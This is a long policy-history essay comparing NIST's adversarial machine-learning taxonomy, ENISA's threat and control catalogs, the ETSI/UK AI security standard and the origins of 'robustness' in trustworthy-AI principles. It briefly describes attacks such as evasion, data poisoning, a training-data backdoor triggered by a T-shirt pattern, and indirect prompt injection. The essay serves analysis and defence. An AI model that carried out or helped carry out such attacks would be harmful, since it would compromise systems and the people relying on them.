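NIST took more than four years to finish the first edition of its taxonomy of attacks. In October 2019, it published a draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (NISTIR 8269; Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), which combined more than a dozen earlier surveys. Elham Tabassi worked for NIST and her four coauthors for MITRE. NIST never finalized the draft and withdrew it in March 2023, when it released a replacement.

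| Edition | Writers' organizations | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019, draft | NIST, MITRE | Attacks, defenses, consequences |
| March 2023, draft | NIST, Northeastern University | Stage, goals, capabilities, knowledge |
| January 2024 | NIST, Northeastern, Robust Intelligence | The same four, plus type of system |
| March 2025 | NIST, Northeastern, Cisco, US AI Safety Institute, UK AI Security Institute | The same five |

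The biggest structural change came in the 2023 draft, in which Vassilev and colleagues classified attacks by the attacker's goal. Tabassi and colleagues had treated consequences as a separate dimension, because the result of an attack also depends on the defenses and may differ from what the attacker wanted. Classifying by goal makes it harder to record an attack that fails to achieve the attacker's goal but still does damage. For example, MITRE's printed patches made a detector report some false object more often than the specific one their designers had intended.

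Some definitions also changed. In 2019, an adversarial example was an input with a "small but intentionally worst-case" change. The 2025 glossary requires only that a modified input make a finished model misclassify or misbehave, which fits large, visible stickers much better.

Tabassi and colleagues noted that most research concerned models trained on labeled examples, usually to classify images. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, April Galyardt, Nathan VanHoudnos and a colleague urged NIST to take a broader view, because they expected the taxonomy to shape policy as well as research. NIST released the 2023 draft for comment just over three months after the release of ChatGPT. The draft discussed language models in its introduction but had no chapter on them. Vassilev and colleagues included a chapter on generative AI in the edition they published the following January.

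The 2025 edition added an index with a number for each attack, sections on agents and on real-world attacks, and a list of public benchmarks. It renamed "abuse" to "misuse" and made direct prompt injection one kind of "direct prompting attack". It also dropped two sections, one on whether companies should release their models openly and one on deserialization, a software flaw that can let a model file run an attacker's code when someone opens it. Dropping the deserialization section fits NIST's decision to leave ordinary software flaws to other guides, but companies that download models still have to deal with those flaws.

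NIST brought in more outside writers as the subject grew. Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University wrote the 2023 draft. They thanked the National Security Agency, the FBI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office and Google, among others, for comments. Two employees of Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, joined for the next edition. One was Hyrum Anderson, who coauthored the 2023 book on attacks that described the commission's work. Cisco had bought the company by the 2025 edition, which also had a writer from each of the two government institutes, including the American one, which was part of NIST.

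Cisco described the work as a transatlantic partnership to document the threats comprehensively and align the two regions' approaches. Cisco sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits when an official document describes many of them. The document cites published research throughout and plainly describes defenses that fail, which somewhat reduces the risk that it serves as a sales pitch.

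When NIST released the March 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, it said it planned to update the report every year. According to the edition's web page, NIST corrected the writers' affiliations that April and in June noted an error in the index that it would fix in a later version. A 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared. In May 2026, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, added the 2025 edition to its database of AI policies.

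### Where NIST puts robustness

NIST's best-known AI document is its Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from January 2023 on how organizations should find and manage the risks of AI. It lists seven sets of characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first, "valid and reliable", includes accuracy and robustness. NIST defined robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances, a definition taken from an international technical specification.

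NIST lists adversarial examples, poisoning and model theft under the characteristic "secure and resilient". It puts robustness under a separate heading, though it notes that robustness and resilience are related. The 2016 federal research plan had made much the same division.

The taxonomy does not follow this division, although its writers say in each edition since 2023 that they adopt the framework's concepts of security, resilience and robustness. The meaning of "robustness" has changed from one version to the next:

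| Edition | Meaning of "robustness" |
|---|---|
| 2019 draft | Reliable operation across a range of conditions, including attacks |
| 2023 draft and 2024 edition | Measures to manage the consequences of deliberate attacks |
| 2025 edition | The ability to withstand security and privacy attacks |

The 2019 meaning of "robustness" came from NIST's general cybersecurity glossary and covered both accidents and attacks, while the later meanings concern attackers. Vassilev and colleagues cite the Risk Management Framework for the 2025 meaning, although the framework uses the broader meaning and puts attacks under security. Their own glossary does not define "robustness".

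A developer could therefore follow the framework, test a medical classifier on scans from several hospitals, and truthfully report that it is robust in NIST's sense. A buyer who had read only the taxonomy would think this meant that the classifier resists attack. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in their closing pages. They write that resistance to attack overlaps with security, safety and other qualities of trustworthy AI but does not fall entirely under any of them, and that the relationship still needs to be worked out.

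### What the taxonomy has been used for

Researchers cited the taxonomy before NIST finished it. In *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023) compared the 2019 draft with reports by the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had produced its own taxonomy. The team, mostly from a Japanese national research institute, wanted something more useful to an organization that has to protect a whole system. They listed everything of value in such a system, from its data sources to the finished program, and asked who could tamper with each part and what would prevent it. They also included attacks that the earlier taxonomies had left out, such as inputs designed to exhaust a system's computing resources. NIST's 2023 draft, published two months later, also covered those attacks.

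NIST intended the taxonomy to inform later standards and practical guides, and in 2025 it began to write some. In August, it proposed "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its large catalog of security controls, such as rules on who may access a system and what the system must log, to particular uses. The proposal covered generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. In December, NIST released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI in cyberdefense, and defending against attackers who use AI.

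The overlays could have more practical effect than the taxonomy, because federal agencies must already apply controls from NIST's catalog to their information systems. The taxonomy describes indirect prompt injection but does not require agencies to do anything about it. If an agency adopts an overlay that restricts what an email assistant may send, its auditors can check whether it has applied the restriction.

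## What did European cybersecurity agencies recommend?

European cybersecurity agencies recommended that organizations combine ordinary computer security with a smaller set of defenses made for machine learning. The EU's agency, ENISA, published long catalogs of threats and defenses in 2020 and 2021, and national agencies added shorter guides. In December 2025, a voluntary British code became a European standard. Researchers had already broken some of the defenses ENISA listed. The standard requires AI systems to withstand attacks but doesn't specify how strong an attack they must withstand.

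### Seventy-four threats

The first of the catalogs was ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), which the agency calls a "threat landscape", meaning an overview of what can go wrong in a field and who might cause it. A working group of 15 people advised on it, drawn from companies such as Airbus and Mastercard, universities, and government bodies including Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). ETSI, a European standards organization, was an observer.

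ENISA divided the life of an AI system into stages, from setting a business goal to maintaining the finished model. For each stage, it listed what an organization would need to protect, such as data, models and software tools, and how each could fail. It identified 74 threats in eight categories. These include adversarial examples, but several categories cover threats that involve no attacker, such as accidents, malfunctions, outages and natural disasters. NIST's taxonomy leaves accidents out.

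One of the 74 threats is a backdoor in a surveillance system. The attacker adds a picture with a certain pattern to the training data and labels it "policeman". The attacker can then wear a T-shirt with that pattern and carry a gun past the camera without setting off an alarm.

ENISA took the term "robustness" from an EU expert group's checklist for trustworthy AI and treated it as one of several properties that an attack can damage. It said robustness may be reduced when an attack harms a system's integrity or availability. Under this rule, a privacy attack that only reveals training data doesn't affect robustness, because it harms confidentiality. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by contrast, robustness includes resistance to privacy attacks. In a footnote, ENISA also applied the term to natural variation in a system's surroundings.

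The evidence that anyone was attacking AI systems was weak. ENISA wrote that there had "already been reported cases of malicious attacks" and cited three items, none of which seems to document a malicious attack on a working AI system. One was an article on deepfakes, which deceive people rather than models. Another was a 2017 news story about an experiment with altered road signs, and the third was an academic paper on attacks against medical machine learning.

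ENISA argued that the risk depends on the sector and called for a "toolbox" of concrete defenses. It put off the question of which weaknesses make each threat possible. Two months later came *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), which ENISA wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

### Forty algorithms and 37 controls

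ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) covers both tasks, mainly for teams that build machine-learning systems. The agency collected more than 200 documents, about half of them on security, and interviewed its working group. It selected 40 common algorithms and recorded what kind of data each takes, how it learns, whether a person can explain its decisions, and whether it gives a probability with its answer.

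The list is uneven. Alongside linear regression and the language model GPT-3, it includes gradient descent, which is a procedure for training models rather than a kind of model. ENISA filed GPT-3 under classification, although it described the model as producing human-like text. It filed MobileNet, a family of small networks best known for classifying images, under clustering, the grouping of unlabeled data.

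These errors did little harm because the survey of 40 algorithms had little effect on ENISA's advice. ENISA concluded that its security measures apply to all algorithms and that only the technique for carrying them out varies. The survey did show that most published defenses are for models trained on labeled examples, so a team using another kind of model had fewer to choose from.

ENISA started from its earlier list and settled on six main threats and seven sub-threats. The six are evasion, poisoning, "oracle" attacks (learning about a model by querying it), leaks of the model or its data, compromised software components, and failure or malfunction. The sub-threats include a project team's failure to report a security incident, which is a management problem.

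ENISA then listed the vulnerabilities behind each threat. Some appear under several threats, such as poor management of access rights, which is listed under oracle attacks, poisoning, leaks, compromised components and human error. Finally, ENISA matched the vulnerabilities with 37 controls, or measures that reduce risk. Twenty-one are ordinary security practices, such as giving staff no more access than they need, and 16 are specific to machine learning. For the ordinary ones, ENISA drew on NIST's general catalog of security controls and on ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security.

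### From evasion to a control

A company building a classifier that reads road signs, for example, would find the vulnerability "lack of training based on adversarial attacks" listed under evasion. The matching control is to add "some adversarial examples" to the training data. An annex lists five techniques for doing this, starting with standard adversarial training, with references.

ENISA recommended adversarial training but did not specify how many examples to add, how large the changes should be, or how to test the result. These choices matter because, as DARPA had pointed out in 2019, adversarial training works only for the kind of change engineers choose in advance.

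ENISA also placed this control too early, in the stages when a team collects, cleans and prepares data. In standard adversarial training, developers compute new adversarial examples throughout training, because the most harmful change to an input depends on the model's current parameters. A team that added only one fixed batch beforehand would get a much weaker defense.

ENISA also listed defenses against evasion that researchers had already defeated. For a "more resilient model design", it suggested defensive distillation, in which developers train a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces, so that the second network's answers change less abruptly as its input changes. To limit what a model reveals, it listed gradient masking, which hides the information an attacker uses to calculate the most harmful change to an input. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how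 researchers test defenses, reports that Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, and that Athalye and colleagues broke seven defenses that obscured gradients, all from a single 2018 conference. Both results came out at least three years before ENISA's report.

ENISA warned that attackers often need very little information about a model, and that those who adapt to a defense may get around it. It wrote that there was "no silver bullet". But it didn't mark either technique as broken, and the table listed both alongside adversarial training as if all three were equally good.

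### The cost to performance

ENISA was more open about drawbacks, concluding that security controls often force a trade-off with performance. It wrote that differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's performance, and that developers who alter inputs to disrupt an attack should avoid degrading normal inputs. Explainable models can be easier to attack because their decisions are easier to understand.

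The report gives no figures for this trade-off, which can be large, as it was for the eye-scan classifier that Mouton and colleagues trained to resist attacks. A hospital would want to know the likely loss before adopting the control.

ENISA acknowledged that nobody had validated the machine-learning controls in depth or agreed on how to apply them. It asked researchers to develop standard benchmarks and wanted their use enforced so that organizations would choose the most effective defenses. Until then, each team had to weigh the controls against its own threats and test for drawbacks itself.

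### Where ENISA and NIST disagree

ENISA's 2021 categories overlap with those in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, but the two agencies drew the boundaries differently.

| What happens | ENISA, 2021 | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters an input to a finished model | Evasion | Evasion |
| Someone corrupts the training data | Poisoning | Poisoning |
| Someone queries a model to copy it or learn about its training data | Oracle | Privacy attack |
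| An input makes the model waste computing time | Failure or malfunction | Availability breakdown |
| Someone steals the model file from a server | Model disclosure | Outside the taxonomy |
| A user makes a mistake | Failure or malfunction | Outside the taxonomy |
| Hidden text gives a language model new instructions | No separate class | Indirect prompt injection |

The last difference mostly reflects timing, since ENISA wrote almost a year before ChatGPT's release. The disagreement over "oracle" attacks is more basic. ENISA defined them by method, as a series of carefully chosen queries, and noted that they can be used to prepare evasion or poisoning attacks. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. If someone sends 1,000 queries to a malware detector and uses the answers to disguise a virus, this would count as an oracle attack followed by evasion under ENISA's scheme but as a single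 black-box evasion attack under NIST's, so incident totals would differ between the two.

ENISA's broader scope suits a security manager, who has to deal with stolen files and careless staff as well as adversarial examples, while NIST's narrower scope is better for comparing research. But ENISA puts inputs built to exhaust a model in the same class as accidental breakdowns, although only the former require a defense against an intelligent opponent.

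The agencies also defined adversarial examples differently. In 2020, ENISA described changes "imperceptible to the human eye", and in 2021 it still defined evasion by small changes to the input. However, its 2021 example was an image projected onto a house to make a self-driving car brake, which would be visible to anyone on the street. By 2025, NIST no longer required the change to be small.

### ENISA's advice in 2023

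ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (March 2023) argued that general standards such as ISO 27001 could reduce many of the risks if organizations had guidance on applying them to AI. It also described a narrow view of AI cybersecurity, which is limited to protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a broad view, which adds qualities of trustworthy AI, including robustness.

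That June, ENISA published its *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, which arranges advice in three layers. The bottom layer covers ordinary security for the computers and networks that AI runs on, the middle layer covers threats specific to AI, and the top layer covers particular sectors, such as health or energy. Starting with ordinary security is consistent with the 2021 report, in which most of the controls were not about machine learning.

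At an ENISA conference the same month, a speaker presented NIST's draft taxonomy, then three months old. This was one way American terms reached European officials. European views also reached NIST, since Germany's BSI was among the bodies that had commented on the draft.

### What national bodies added

Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, published *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* (2023), a short practical guide to evasion, poisoning and information extraction attacks for developers who are new to them. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, focused on the system around the model in its 2024 recommendations for generative AI.

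Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published principles for the security of machine learning in 2022, advising developers to identify the threats to their own system and limit what an attacker can learn about it. The NCSC preferred principles to a checklist because defenses change quickly and systems differ.

TNO, a Dutch research institute rather than an agency, reviewed published defenses in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues. The paper sorts the defenses by the stage of a model's life at which a developer would apply them, using a six-stage lifecycle from ETSI. It notes that a defense at one stage can stop an attack at another. For example, having several models vote on each answer makes the system harder to copy and may also weaken evasion and poisoning attacks.

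Some of the defenses act before training. Wikipedia periodically releases copies of its articles, and many developers train on them. An attacker who knows the schedule can insert false text just before the copy is made, leaving editors too little time to remove it. Brink and colleagues recommend collecting data from varied sources at unpredictable times, so that the attacker can't plan around the schedule.

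Another group of defenses changes how the model learns. A Parseval network limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the limit is 2, moving the input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.2, which makes it harder for a tiny change to flip the answer. Brink and colleagues judged Parseval networks the most promising of three similar methods, but they take a lot of computation.

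They also favored "feature squeezing", which reduces the number of colors in an image and smooths out differences between neighboring pixels. This may remove a faint adversarial pattern. The system can also compare the model's answers before and after squeezing and treat a large difference as a sign of attack. But squeezing discards real detail and, like image compression, may not stop an attacker who expects it.

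Brink and colleagues were clearer than ENISA about gradient masking. They wrote that newer attacks defeated it when the attacker had full access to the model, and that other attackers could get around it with a substitute model. They did not test any defenses, so their rankings depend on what the original researchers reported. They also found that many supposed breakthroughs were small variations on existing methods under new names.

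Brink and colleagues illustrate the field's growth by comparing 24 papers on defenses in 2014 with 5,415 in 2023. But the 2023 search counted any article that contained the words "adversarial", "machine", "learning" and "cyber", so many of those papers probably concern other topics.

### How a British code became a European standard

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out to write a fixed set of requirements that a buyer could put in a contract, which none of this advice had provided. In May 2024, its *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed a voluntary code that would become the basis for a global technical standard.

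DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the plan, 80% agreed with it and 11% did not. Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately.

Respondents were less satisfied with the level of detail. Of those who answered, 45% thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, 32% thought it was not, and the rest didn't know. DSIT wrongly called the 45% "a majority" and cited this support as one reason for not adding more detailed provisions. It commissioned a separate implementation guide instead. It also added a thirteenth principle, on how to dispose of models and data.

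DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free, and its process is usually fast. DSIT published the code on January 31, 2025, and ETSI issued a technical specification based on it that April. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, the specification divides the 13 principles into 72 items that an organization can track. On December 8, ETSI adopted the European standard as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

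The ETSI standard keeps much of the British text. Its central provision on attacks matches the one in the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* word for word. ETSI also left in a reference to "the voluntary Code", which makes little sense in the standard, and kept DSIT's definition of "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. DSIT presumably meant indirectly affected.

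The European standard is therefore largely British in origin. Among organizations that told DSIT where they were based, 54% were in the UK and only 7% elsewhere in Europe. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the industry association techUK says the standard also drew on the guidelines for secure AI development that NCSC had published with its American counterpart. The standard is now influencing British policy in turn, since DSIT promises in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to update the code to match ETSI's text.

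ETSI's standard lists documents from ENISA, BSI and NIST only as further reading, and ETSI states that companies can comply without them. The standard cites NIST's taxonomy under one principle, on evaluating threats. It cites the older edition, although the newer one had been out for nine months.

### What the standard requires against attacks

ETSI's standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of the more specific measures against attacks are only recommendations.

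| Concern | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks in general | Design the system to withstand them | Use independent security testers |
| Poisoning | Document where public training data came from and how the model uses it | Record the web address and time of collection; check logs for odd behavior |
| Attacks through an online service | Apply controls, such as limits on how fast customers can send queries | Check whether outputs let users work out private details of the model or its training data |
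| Threats the developer can't fix | Tell the organization that runs the system, which must tell its users | Describe the possible impact and what to do about it |

In its provisions on poisoning, ETSI assumes that developers will usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. If researchers report that a website served altered images during a certain week, a developer with good records can check whether it collected anything from that site that week. The records help the developer identify the affected models, though they don't prevent the attack.

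The first requirement in the table is much harder to apply. Developers and operators "shall ensure" that systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, but ETSI doesn't specify a type of attacker, size of change or minimum accuracy. No known defense stops every attack, so nobody can meet the requirement literally. ETSI acknowledges under the next principle that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls people apply.

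A threat model could make the requirement specific enough to test. ETSI requires developers and operators to analyze threats, but only recommends that they cover attacks specific to AI. Its examples are poisoning and two privacy attacks, but not evasion, which officials had used to illustrate the danger since 2016. A company could still test against a weak attacker, pass, and say it had followed the standard. A stricter test would belong in TS 104 216, a companion specification on assessing compliance.

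National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia adopted it almost immediately. The Estonian catalog entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports. A company that follows the standard can show customers that it took recognized precautions, but does not appear to gain a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, whose Article 15 covers attacks on high-risk systems.

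## Why did robustness become a standard requirement of trustworthy AI?

"Trustworthy AI" is the policy label for AI that meets a list of requirements. Since 2019, robustness has been on the lists of the European Commission's expert group, the OECD and NIST. The expert group, which drafted the first of these lists, seems to have taken the word from engineering, where it meant coping with errors and changed conditions, and to have kept it because few people objected. Adversarial research influenced what the group included under robustness more than its choice of the word.

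### The EU draft of December 2018

In June 2018, the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines for AI and, separately, policy recommendations. Its 52 members came from universities, companies, trade unions, consumer organizations and other bodies. The group had six months to produce a first version of the guidelines, and it opened its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) to public comment on December 18. The guidelines were to be voluntary.

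The group gave trustworthy AI two components. One was "ethical purpose", meaning respect for fundamental rights, the law and certain core values. The other was that AI should be "technically robust and reliable", because people with good intentions can still cause harm if they have not mastered the technology. This reason concerns accidents and would apply even if nobody attacked AI systems.

The group then listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, to stress that they were equally important. Robustness and safety were separate requirements. Robustness covered reliability and reproducibility, accuracy, resilience to attack, and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, such as asking a human operator before continuing. Safety meant that a system does what it is supposed to without harming people, resources or the environment.

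Under "Resilience to Attack", the group wrote that AI systems, "like all software systems", can have vulnerabilities. Its example was hacking, which could change a system's data or behavior or shut it down. The group also covered accidents in the same paragraph, writing that malice or "exposure to unexpected situations" can corrupt data, and that people may tamper with data on purpose or by mistake.

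The group discussed attacks specific to machine learning in other parts of the draft. It covered poisoning under data governance, where it warned that malicious data can change a system's behavior, especially if the system keeps learning, and advised developers to keep a record of the data they feed it. It covered evasion in a passage on explaining AI decisions, where it wrote that small changes to the data can lead a neural network to confuse a school bus with an ostrich, and that someone might use this weakness to deceive the system.

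Two other passages mention attacks briefly. In one, the group wrote that AI must be able to "take adversarial data and attacks into account" by design. In the other, it suggested that testers consider adversarial tests and "bounty hunting", or paying outsiders to find flaws. The robustness requirement itself mentions hacking but not adversarial examples, such as the altered images that a classifier labeled as ostriches.

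### From ten requirements to seven

The group presented its final guidelines on April 8, 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final version made robustness more prominent and combined it with safety.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components of trustworthy AI | Ethical purpose; technical robustness | Lawful; ethical; robust |
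| Number of requirements | Ten | Seven |
| Robustness and safety | Two requirements | One, "technical robustness and safety" |
| Resilience to attack | Third of four topics under robustness | First topic under the combined requirement, now with "security" |
| Fallback plan | Last topic under robustness | Second topic, together with "general safety" |
| Integrity of data | Under data governance | Under "privacy and data governance" |

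The new order could mean that the group had become more concerned about attacks, but it could also be an editorial change. The draft had covered malicious data under data integrity, which now shared a requirement with privacy. The group therefore still separated data integrity from resilience to attack, although poisoning belongs to both.

Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who had coordinated the group at the Commission, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Many commenters complained that the draft confused ethics with law, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The group formed a small legal task force, which split the first component in two, so that AI had to be both lawful and ethical. This dispute over ethics and law also changed robustness from one of two components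 to one of three.

The number of requirements fell from ten to seven because the group merged four pairs and added one requirement, on societal and environmental well-being. It merged human oversight with human autonomy, data governance with privacy, accessible design with non-discrimination, and robustness with safety. Because the group shortened the whole list this way, the merger of robustness with safety is weak evidence that it had reconsidered how accidents relate to attacks.

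The group also widened the meaning of robustness. Under its final guidelines, AI should be robust from a social as well as a technical perspective. A system could presumably pass every laboratory test and still fail this requirement if it caused unintended harm where people used it, which tests against noise or altered pixels cannot measure.

### The OECD principle in 2019 and 2024

The OECD was working on its own list at the same time. In May 2018 it agreed to form a group of more than 50 experts, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. An OECD committee approved a draft in mid-March, and ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on May 22. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the OECD's then 36 members and six other countries as signatories. An OECD recommendation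 is not legally binding, but governments that sign one are expected to do their best to follow it.

In the 2019 wording of the OECD's Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", which the OECD (2024) still printed shortly before revising it, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and "other adverse conditions". Developers and operators should also manage risks at every stage and keep records that let others trace a system's data and decisions.

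The OECD's Principle 1.4 does not mention attacks, only "adverse conditions", which could mean fog, a broken sensor or an intruder. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a page that explains the principle, defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, "including digital security risks". On this definition, robustness includes at least part of security, so the terms "robust" and "secure" overlap.

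In May 2024, the OECD changed the principle, partly in response to generative AI.

| | May 2019 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to avoid | Safety risks | Safety and security risks |
| Control of a harmful system | Not mentioned | People can override, repair or retire it safely |
| Integrity of information | Not mentioned | Mechanisms to strengthen it, where technically feasible |
| Traceability and risk management | In principle 1.4 | Moved to the principle on accountability |

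The first change makes it clearer that the principle covers attacks. The addition on information integrity takes the principle further from engineering, because a chatbot can resist every known attack and still help people spread falsehoods. The OECD also added a request for safeguards against intentional misuse to its principle on human rights and democratic values, although principle 1.4 still refers to misuse. A company therefore has to read both principles to learn what the OECD expects it to do about hostile users.

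The OECD and the EU group probably influenced each other, which makes their agreement less impressive. In December 2018 the EU group still kept robustness and safety apart. The OECD committee approved its draft, which combined them in one principle, on March 14–15, 2019, and the EU group met on March 18–19 for the last time before adopting its own text. These dates don't show which body combined the two first. But Nozha Boujemaa, a French computer scientist, and Robert Kroplewski, who represented Poland's digital minister, belonged to both groups, and the OECD's list of participants includes two European Commission officials.

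The EU group's guidelines and the OECD's AI principles both quickly gained political support. The Commission welcomed the guidelines on the day the group published them, and G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019. The EU group's policy recommendations, also published that June, asked the EU to consider binding rules on traceability, auditing and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. Writers of later lists could copy the word "robustness" from these two, so later lists are poor evidence of why anyone chose it.

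### How technical standards define it

International standards define robustness more precisely and place it closer to reliability than to security. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on testing neural networks, describes robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under "locally varying conditions". It also notes that ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, makes robustness a part of reliability. NIST's Risk Management Framework treats robustness similarly.

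ISO/IEC describes formal methods of assessing robustness, which rely on proof, and statistical methods, which estimate performance from a sample of changes. Both reasonably count as assessing "robustness", but only the formal methods address the worst case that an attacker looks for.

### Research on attacks

Adversarial research may have led officials to add robustness to their lists of requirements for trustworthy AI by showing them that AI is fragile. If so, we would expect the drafters to have justified the requirement with adversarial examples, or cited the papers that describe them, and to have worded it to cover deliberately altered inputs.

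The ostrich is a well-known example from the early work on deep networks, so at least some members of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence knew the research. But the group used it to argue for AI that people can explain. To justify requiring robustness, it wrote about developers who lack mastery of the technology. It could have written its paragraph on hacking without knowing about adversarial examples.

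The famous experiments appeared between 2013 and 2017, early enough to influence drafters in 2018. But so did many other things, so the timing is weak evidence that the experiments influenced them. The 2016 US research plan is more informative. It listed attacks on machine learning as a research area but used "robust" only for accidents, which shows that officials could take the research seriously without calling the problem robustness.

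The lack of citations does not rule out influence, however. Lists of principles have little room for evidence, and a picture of a misclassified panda can influence a committee that never cites it. By 2018, researchers also used "robustness" to mean resistance to attack, and the computer scientists in the EU group would probably have known this. The research may have made them more willing to accept the word and to include attacks under it. A later European Commission (2022) report covered data poisoning and adversarial examples in sections under the heading "Vulnerabilities of machine learning", which is the language of computer security.

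### An engineering word

Engineers used the term "robustness" long before anyone attacked a neural network. If the drafters of AI policy documents borrowed the engineering meaning, the term should appear next to reliability and accuracy, with an explanation mainly in terms of errors and faults.

The EU draft treats robustness mainly as a matter of safety. It calls for algorithms "robust enough to deal with errors or inconsistencies", and three of its four topics under robustness would make sense even without attackers. Its fallback plan, which is typical of safety engineering, lets the system switch to fixed rules or wait for a person when a statistical model runs into trouble. The 2016 US plan and the ISO/IEC standards use "robustness" in much the same way.

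Both groups also included people who could have introduced the word "robustness". The EU group had engineers and computer scientists. The OECD group included the managing director of IEEE, a large engineering association that writes standards, and the chair of ISO/IEC's committee on AI contributed to one of its subgroups. This doesn't show who proposed the word, which was common enough that nobody needed to bring it in from a technical field.

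The main problem with this explanation is that the EU draft had a section on attacks, which the engineering meaning of robustness does not require. The engineering meaning can explain the heading and most of its contents, but the drafters must have taken "Resilience to Attack" from somewhere else.

### AI safety researchers

A third possibility is that the word came from people who worry about the long-term dangers of AI. "Robust and Beneficial" was the slogan of a 2015 open letter on the direction of AI research, and the US officials who wrote the 2016 plan cited the paper that accompanied it. If the letter's supporters brought about the requirement, later lists should use similar language, the supporters should appear among the drafters, and the drafters should have accepted the supporters' requests.

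The EU draft asked for AI that has an ethical purpose and is technically robust, which is close to the letter's "beneficial" and "robust". But the EU group could have arrived at this pair without reading the letter, since many engineers distinguish between building the right thing and building it properly. According to Smuha, the first theoretical text the group worked from was a statement by the Commission's own advisory group on ethics in science.

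The OECD group's membership is also suggestive. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind were invited experts. Clark had coauthored *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI, with Hyrum Anderson, who later worked on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, among others. But the group had more than 50 people, most of whom worked for governments, companies or other organizations with different concerns.

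In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Avin and Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge praised the EU group's draft for including both robustness and safety. They asked the group to treat the two separately, saying they "work best as stand-alone requirements". They defined a robust system as one that is secure and can cope with errors, and a safe system as one that does not harm users, resources or the environment. They compared AI to a bridge, which people would trust only if it was reliable, resilient to attack and safe to use. Each subject also had its own field of research.

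The consultation closed on February 1, 2019, and about two months later the group published a list that combined the two requirements. Avin and Belfield's request was easy to grant because they had asked the group to keep something it already had.

They also suggested ways to meet the requirements, mostly from the *Malicious Use* report, which they had coauthored. Developers could use tools that automatically generate adversarial data or detect attempts to copy a model. Red teams could attack a system before it went into use. Researchers who found a harmful input could report it privately to the developer before publishing it, as they already do with ordinary software flaws. These suggestions were much more specific about attacks on machine learning than the draft's requirement on robustness.

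Disagreements inside the group also count against the idea that AI safety researchers controlled the wording. According to Smuha, the most divisive subject was whether to list artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn any intellectual task a person can, among the concerns. The members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. The group evidently included people worried about long-term risk, and they had trouble getting their main concern into the text. They may well have supported robustness, but the other members could support it too.

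### Cybersecurity agencies

If the robustness requirement came from cybersecurity bodies, their officials should appear on the membership lists, the texts should refer to security standards, and those bodies should have used the term "robustness" before the ethics groups did.

The texts do contain some of their vocabulary. The EU group wrote about vulnerabilities, hacking and "security-by-design". The OECD cited its earlier recommendations on digital security and cryptography in the 2019 preamble to its principles. Governments were also discussing attacks on AI as a security matter. Eleven days before the EU draft appeared, the Commission published a plan it had drawn up with the member states. The plan's section on security called for a better understanding of "how AI technologies can be protected from attacks", a passage Avin and Belfield quoted in their submission.

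The evidence from the group's membership is much weaker. No cybersecurity agency appears on the OECD's list of participants, although an ISO expert on cryptography and IT security helped one of the subgroups. Most of the government members worked for ministries of economics, digital affairs or communications.

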